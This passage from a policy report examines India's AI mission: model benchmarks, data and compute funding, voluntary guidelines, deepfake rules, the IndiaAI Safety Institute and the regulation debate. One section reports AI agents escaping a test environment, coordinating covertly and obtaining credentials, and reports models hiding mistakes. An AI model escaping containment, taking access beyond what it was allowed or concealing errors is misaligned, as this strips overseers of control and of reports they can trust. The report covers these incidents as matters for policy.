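| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 (Kimi K3) | 77.1 (Inkling) | 49.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 91.6 (Claude Opus 5) | not reported | 81.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 82.6 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | not reported | 71.7 |

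Sarvam is furthest behind on tasks that take many steps, such as those in BrowseComp. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7 and Sarvam-105B scored 11.2. These scores may exaggerate the gap, because Claude could use tools such as web search and Sarvam does not mention tools for its own score. The gap has grown since August because the leading laboratories have released stronger models.

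Inkling is large for a "mid-sized" model, with 975 billion parameters, nine times as many as Sarvam-105B. Sarvam-105B does well against open models closer to its own size. It scored 78.7 on GPQA Diamond, while the three models Sarvam chose for comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scored between 75.0 and 80.1. All three were released in the second half of 2025. Sarvam has therefore shown that an Indian team can train a competent model from scratch, but not that it can train one close to the frontier.

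Most of the other teams can't be judged, because 10 of the 12 organisations selected by February 2026 had published no scores in any of the eight fields by August. No Indian model had a score in cybersecurity, image understanding, video understanding or scientific research. Agarwal and Jain are strictly right that a missing score is not evidence of a weak model, but developers rarely hide good results, and some of these teams had been selected more than a year earlier. Agarwal and Jain propose requiring publicly funded teams to publish scores, with outside testers checking some of them. This would be an inexpensive way to find out how well the models perform.

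### Should India train its own models?

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, warned in November 2026 that India could become a "digital colony". "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, comparing this to the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth (Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026)). He has a commercial interest in the argument, but it is still worth considering.

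Raghavan's case is partly about language. Foreign developers train mostly on English, while by the figure he cited, 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language. Adapting a foreign model helps, but the developer usually keeps its way of splitting words into tokens, so savings like those from IndicShift are much easier to get by training from scratch. But he acknowledged that foreign models have improved in Indian languages.

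He also argues against depending on foreign AI because a foreign company can learn from Indian users' data and a foreign government could restrict access. This is a good argument against relying on services such as ChatGPT. It is weaker against foreign models with open weights, which an Indian company can run on its own servers without sending data abroad, and which nobody outside can switch off. India would still have to wait for others to release better versions, and they might stop.

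Training models in India does not end its dependence on other countries either, because all the selected teams use imported chips, as Sachdeva points out. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country decides what it must control and relies on others for the rest. They add that a country can lose control of a model after its release if nobody there can monitor and update it.

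Indian developers already build their own models and use foreign ones. Avataar AI, one of the 12 selected teams, made its video model Varya by distilling Alibaba's Wan 2.2, which means it trained Varya to imitate the Chinese model. The government nevertheless described Avataar's model to parliament as a notable indigenous one. The new Token Factory service from Sarvam sells access to foreign models alongside Sarvam's own. ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Sarvam also announced a platform with models of 7 and 70 billion parameters for banks, government bodies and startups to adapt.

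Supporters of adapting foreign models can cite the "late-movers' advantage" that NITI Aayog described in 2018. The money saved could help schools, clinics and government offices use AI. Sachdeva found little evidence in early 2026 that government or industry was using the new Indian models at scale, and training more of them will not solve that.

India has good reason to build speech and language models the size of Sarvam's current ones. Sarvam's reported computing bill is only 2.4% of the mission's outlay, and the work trained people who can build the next model. The case is weaker for Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model, which is intended for coding, cybersecurity, biomolecules and additive manufacturing. Indian languages matter little in those fields and foreign models are far ahead, so reducing dependence on foreign models would have to justify almost the whole cost.

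### What AIKosh holds

AIKosh had 7,541 datasets and 273 models from 20 sectors in February 2026, according to PIB. It had 367 datasets in spring 2025. Government and non-government bodies contribute the data, and registered users can download it. Developers also use the platform to distribute models, including both of Sarvam's. A 2017 government licence lets people reuse non-sensitive public data, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 governs personal data.

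The number of datasets is a poor measure of quality, because one dataset can be a short table or thousands of hours of speech. The twentyfold rise in under a year probably came mostly from importing existing collections, since recording and labelling new material is slow. By December 2025 AIKosh had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, or three to four downloads for each dataset listed two months later. The government has not shown which datasets people downloaded or what they built with them. The mission was still discussing how to "unlock the potential" of India's data at a workshop in August 2026 (Odisha Diary's *IndiaAI Mission Organises Workshop on AIKosh to Strengthen India’s AI-Ready Data Ecosystem* (2026)).

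### Chips or data?

The mission allots 44% of its budget to computing and 2% to the datasets platform. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that additional money should go to data. Computing gets cheaper every year whether or not India subsidises it. Human-written text in Indian languages is getting scarcer, because machine-written text is filling the web, privacy rules make collection more expensive, and some languages are losing their last fluent speakers, so recordings not made now may be impossible to make later. Sahdev would pay for fieldwork with speakers' consent and for scanning court records, university theses and All India Radio's tapes.

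He is wrong to describe the mission as buying chips that will soon be scrap, because private companies own the GPUs and bear the loss as they age. The budget shares also make the imbalance look larger than it is, because chips cost far more than microphones and the government also collects language data outside the mission, through its translation platform Bhashini. Bhashini's head, Amitabh Nag, was promoting data collection by citizens in December 2026 (Webindia123's *Data is the oil for AI models* (2026)).

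The best reply to Sahdev is that data is of little use without machines to train on it. Singh and Sengupta express this in a formula for a country's control over its models, *M*:

*M* = min{1, 1 − e^(−*ax*) + *θDC*}

Here *x* is direct spending on models and *a* is how productive that spending is. *D* and *C* are the country's data and computing capacity, each between 0 and 1, and *θ* is how strongly they reinforce each other. Because *D* and *C* are multiplied, if either is zero, the other adds nothing to this term.

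But the same formula supports Sahdev if data is scarcer than computing. Suppose computing is 0.8 and data is 0.1, which gives a product of 0.08. Adding 0.1 to computing raises the product to 0.09, while adding 0.1 to data raises it to 0.16. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. However, officials complain that demand for GPUs is too low, and Soket's founder was unsure he would get money to prepare his data, which suggests that data is now the tighter constraint for at least some teams.

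India could act on this without giving up chips. MeitY could have doubled the datasets platform's five-year allocation with the unspent part of its original 2025–26 budget.

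## How does India handle the risks of AI?

India handles the risks of AI mostly through laws written for other purposes, along with voluntary guidelines and, since February 2026, binding rules on deepfakes. It has no general AI law, and no public body has clear power to test a model before release or to delay it. A government committee concluded in November 2025 that India did not need a separate AI law, but by October 2026 the IT minister thought it did.

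### The permission rule of March 2024

The government's first approach was much stricter. On 1 March 2024, six days before the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, MeitY told online platforms in an advisory to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still under test. It also told them to label such models as fallible and to report within 15 days on the action they had taken. A week earlier, the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had accused Google of breaking Indian law over its Gemini chatbot's answer when asked whether the prime minister was a fascist.

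Every chatbot makes mistakes, so the advisory, read literally, required permission for almost all of them. MeitY did not explain how a company should apply or what standard it had to meet, and the Information Technology Act of 2000 contains no licensing system for AI. Startups protested, and Chandrasekhar replied that the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report but kept the warning labels. It still asked platforms to mark synthetic audio and video so that people could trace them.

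### The guidelines of November 2025

MeitY then turned to voluntary guidance. It published a draft in January 2025, received more than 2,500 comments, and in July appointed a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, to write the final text. MeitY released the committee's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) on 5 November.

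The guidelines are based on seven principles, or "sutras", which the committee adapted from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance:

- trust is the foundation
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

Most of these resemble the principles in NITI Aayog's Responsible AI papers of 2021. The exception is "Innovation over restraint", which gives responsible innovation priority over caution, all other things being equal. Other things are rarely equal, so the principle cannot settle a hard case, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. The committee's advice to regulators has the same effect. They should focus on "real and present harm" and avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless these are necessary, which comes close to rejecting the first March 2024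 advisory.

The committee gave two main reasons for relying on existing law. One was that Indian statutes already cover many of the harms. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can be prosecuted under the IT Act and the criminal code, and the data protection law covers companies that train models on personal data without consent. The other was that heavy compliance duties would slow the spread of AI, which the committee saw as a source of growth and better public services. The committee left room for new laws later and for making voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matures.

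The committee also found gaps in existing law. India bans prenatal sex tests because some families abort girls, and the committee worried that people could get around the ban by using AI models that read medical scans. A more general gap is in the IT Act, which protects an "intermediary", such as a social network, from liability for what its users post, provided that the company does not alter the content. A chatbot writes the content itself, so its developer probably does not qualify for this protection. The committee wanted parliament to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Liability would depend on a company's role, the level of risk and the care it took. This is less lenient to companies than NITI Aayog's 2018 proposals, which included a safe harbour from liability.

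To coordinate all this, the committee proposed an AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators, with a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents. If a bank's lending model unfairly rejected women, for example, the bank could report this in confidence and without penalty. Regulators would keep their own databases in a common format, and the national one would draw on them to show which harms were common and why.

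The database would give India badly needed evidence about its own problems. But companies have little to gain from reporting their failures, even confidentially, and the committee did not propose requiring them to. The database does not seem to be running yet. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, still listed it among the recommendations.

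### Which rules are binding?

| Instrument | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content rules, 2026 | Platforms label AI-made content and remove unlawful content quickly | Yes |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Companies have a lawful basis, usually consent, for using personal data | Yes, but most duties start in May 2027 |
| Cybersecurity directions, 2022 | Organisations report cyber incidents within six hours | Yes |
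| Sector regulators' rules | Banks, brokers, insurers and others meet the standards of their sector | Yes, within each sector |
| Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Companies publish transparency reports, handle complaints and adopt voluntary codes | No |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute's guidance | Companies follow draft standards and testing methods | No |

The rules on synthetic content took effect on 20 February 2026 and are India's most specific law on AI. They require the labelling that MeitY had requested in 2024. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and check the answer, and platforms must remove content within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36. The short deadline helps victims of deepfakes, but it leaves platforms almost no time to question an order they think is wrong. The rules also depend on finding the content. A person who makes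 a fake video with an open model on a home computer can leave off the label, and Ravindran and colleagues acknowledged that malicious users can get around watermarks.

Data protection is weaker in practice than in law. The government did not issue the rules that bring the 2023 Digital Personal Data Protection Act into force until November 2025, and it gave companies 18 months to comply with most of them.

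Sector regulators can act faster. Since 2025, for instance, the securities regulator has held the firms it supervises responsible for the output of any AI tools they use, including tools bought from other companies. No equivalent rule covers employers who screen job applicants with AI, because hiring has no such regulator.

### What the IndiaAI Safety Institute does

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models and develop the science of measuring their risks. India signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and joined the Seoul ministerial statement in 2024, both of which support such institutes. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that India should set up its own institute, partly because better testing could help prevent burdensome regulation.

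Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, at the event where MeitY revealed its first GPU prices. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute's research would use Indian datasets and reflect the country's social and linguistic diversity. The institute has a hub-and-spoke design, in which the hub is inside the IndiaAI Mission and the spokes are universities, research bodies and companies that take on projects.

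In May 2025 the mission invited organisations to become partners. According to IndiaAI's call, each partner would set up a "cell" of the institute on its own premises, and the hub would give it work that suited its expertise. The application deadline was later extended from 9 June to 9 July.

The design is cheap and uses experts where they already work, which makes sense in a country with so many languages. It is less suitable for examining a powerful unreleased model, because the developer would find it harder to trust a dozen campuses than a single secure team with trade secrets and possibly dangerous capabilities.

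The mission has funded 13 projects, eight from a first call for proposals and five from a second. Three of the first group give an idea of the range:

- **Machine unlearning.** Researchers at IIT Jodhpur are working on ways to make a generative model forget particular data, such as a person's photographs, without training it again from the beginning. This is difficult because what a model learns from one photograph is spread across many of its parameters, and changing those can damage its other abilities.
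- **ParakhAI.** Civic Data Labs is building an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms. The audits are participatory, which means that people affected by a system, such as applicants for a welfare benefit, help to examine it.
- **Track-LLM.** Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university, and the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre are developing a framework for testing language models. The name stands for transparency, risk assessment, context and knowledge.

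Of the five later projects, three detect deepfakes or other forgeries, one measures gender bias in language models for farming, and one tests language models for security weaknesses. Almost all of the 13 projects deal with harms that Indians already face. None appears to be mainly about loss of control, although the committee listed it as one of its six categories of AI risk.

### Does the institute exist?

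Official texts have described the institute as established since May 2025. Yet an opinion piece from 1 October 2026 is headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

Six days later, Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, gave the best clue to the discrepancy. He said the mission would add to its 13 projects after the "formal constitution" of the institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The phrase is the reporter's, but it implies that the institute had not yet been formally constituted. The government's February summary has the same inconsistency. It recommends the "establishment" of an AI Safety Institute on its first page and later recommends more resources for the existing one.

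The likeliest explanation is that the institute exists as a programme but not yet as an organisation. MeitY has a name, a mandate, a set of grants and a plan for partner cells. What the opinion piece asks for is a body that tests models, and there is little evidence of one:

- **Head and staff.** The government does not appear to have named a director or published a number of staff. In 2025 the contact for prospective partners was a fellow's email address at MeitY.
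- **Budget.** No separate budget seems to be public. The whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar has ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million) over five years, roughly a fifth of Sarvam's reported computing subsidy. Divided equally among the 13 projects, that is ₹1.6 crore each, with nothing left for a central team. Britain started its institute's predecessor with £100 million.
- **Evaluations.** The institute has no known published evaluation of a leading model.
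- **Access.** No agreement with a frontier developer is known. Britain's institute has tested models before their release under such agreements.
- **International standing.** India was not among the founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and it does not seem to have joined since. Ravindran and colleagues wanted the institute to represent India there.

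Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same October event that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". In 2024, researchers at IIT Bombay and elsewhere released IndiBias, which measures prejudice about caste, religion and gender, so his claim is too strong if tests of bias count. But he is right that India has no widely used test of its own for dangerous behaviour. Developing such tests is part of the institute's mandate.

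### The return of the legal question

In April 2026 the government created the coordinating body that the committee had proposed, under the longer name of AI Governance and Economic Group. The committee had suggested the principal scientific adviser as chair, but Vaishnaw leads the group, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*. The members named in IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* include the scientific and economic advisers, the head of NITI Aayog and several senior civil servants, but none of the regulators on the committee's list. A minister can get other ministries to act more easily than an adviser can. However, Vaishnaw also runs MeitY, which promotes and funds Indian AI, so the group is not an independent check on that ministry. MeitY appointed the group's expert committee a few days after the group was formed, according to News On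 AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

Officials expected that, before the end of the month, the group would press for a single legal framework for all companies offering AI in India, including foreign ones. In *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026), one official said that AI posed different problems from the internet companies covered by existing rules. This was less than six months after the guidelines had called a separate law unnecessary.

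Events abroad then made the question more urgent. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped a closed test environment, coordinated through an outside message board and obtained credentials linked to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, including models hiding mistakes and acquiring credentials without permission, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026).

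Ravindran and colleagues had anticipated something similar, warning that AI systems might create covert protocols and work together in ways that caused a loss of control. They recommended audit trails and human approval of critical decisions, with automatic cut-offs where people are too slow, as in high-speed trading. The government has not made these measures general requirements.

On 21 September, officials at the IT ministry said India was not building frontier models, so "there is no reason we should pause any of our research". They added that companies already had to report such incidents as cybersecurity events and that the ministry was tightening the rules on the deadlines and content of those reports (Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026)).

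That duty would require an Indian hospital to report an agent that broke into its computers. It would probably not require an Indian company to report an agent there that hid its mistakes or ignored an instruction without breaching any system, although such behaviour may be the earliest warning of something worse.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. It was to cover safety and security, a "human-first" approach, retraining for workers, and inclusion, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* adds deepfakes and psychological risks to the list. Vaishnaw wanted a "techno-legal" approach, in which technology helps enforce the law. For example, a camera or image generator could attach a record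 of origin to each file, so a platform could apply a labelling rule automatically. He also expected industry to do most of the regulating.

Two weeks later he went further and said that the risks of AI now warranted a law (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)). But the consultation paper missed its early November deadline. On 6 December the press reported that MeitY blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

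The explanation is believable. None of the topics reported in October specifically covered testing frontier models, and a paper focused on deepfakes and skills would have looked incomplete by December. But advanced models will keep changing, and consultation papers are meant to ask questions, so MeitY could have published one before settling the answers.

### Present harms or frontier risks?

Those who favour light rules argue that a general AI law would burden Indian startups that build on models made by others, while the laboratories that create the most dangerous models are abroad. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". India's own best models are well behind the frontier, so restrictions on training them would do little to improve safety.

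Delay can also do harm, since a village clinic may miss cancers if the maker of a diagnostic tool can't afford the paperwork to supply it. The harms that Indians already suffer from AI are specific and often local. Women are the main victims of sexual deepfakes, and hiring or lending models may unfairly disadvantage people because of caste, religion or accent. A regulator with few experts could reasonably start with these harms. ThePrint's *India must govern AI with confidence. Use guardrails, not handcuffs* makes a related argument, citing India's economic reforms of 1991 and its success with digital payments as reasons for confidence.

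Mangalwedhe would still make rules binding for AI used in hiring, credit, insurance and public services, and would reconsider rules for the models themselves if an Indian laboratory trained one at frontier scale or a deployed system caused systemic harm. The second condition is the weak point, because the rules would come only after the harm.

Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, wants an independent regulator now, with powers to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay the release of unsafe models. Low-risk uses would stay under voluntary standards. Without such powers, he argued, an industry body is only a forum for coordination. His company would gain from mandatory testing, but he is right that competing developers have reasons to release models early and that a voluntary code gives nobody the authority to stop them.

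The officials' argument that India is not at the frontier is a good reason not to pause Indian research, but Indians still face risks from models built elsewhere. Banks and government offices in India can use a frontier model as soon as its developer sells it there, and criminals can use one against them from anywhere. The opinion piece of 1 October adds that if India waits, other countries will decide what AI safety means for the developing world. Basis Point Insight's *India's AI Reckoning* calls comprehensive legislation overdue for another reason, the protection of workers.

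A national regulator could keep an unsafe model off the Indian market, but it could not stop someone abroad from using that model to attack an Indian power grid. To guard against such attacks, India needs good cyber defences and some influence over rules made elsewhere. In October, after China and the United States had agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents, Shrivastava said that countries such as India should take part in writing the rules. India would have a better claim to take part if it could contribute its own test results.

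The case for binding rules is therefore strongest for uses of AI that affect people's rights and for the most capable models, and weak for the many small companies that fall into neither group. Mangalwedhe and Padmanabhuni disagree about when to regulate models, but both want India to be able to test AI systems independently. Much of this testing needs no new law. The institute could buy ordinary access to the leading chatbots and publish how they perform in Tamil or Santali, how they treat caste, and how easily users can get harmful instructions from them. Testing a model before release would require either the developer's agreement or a law that mandates it.
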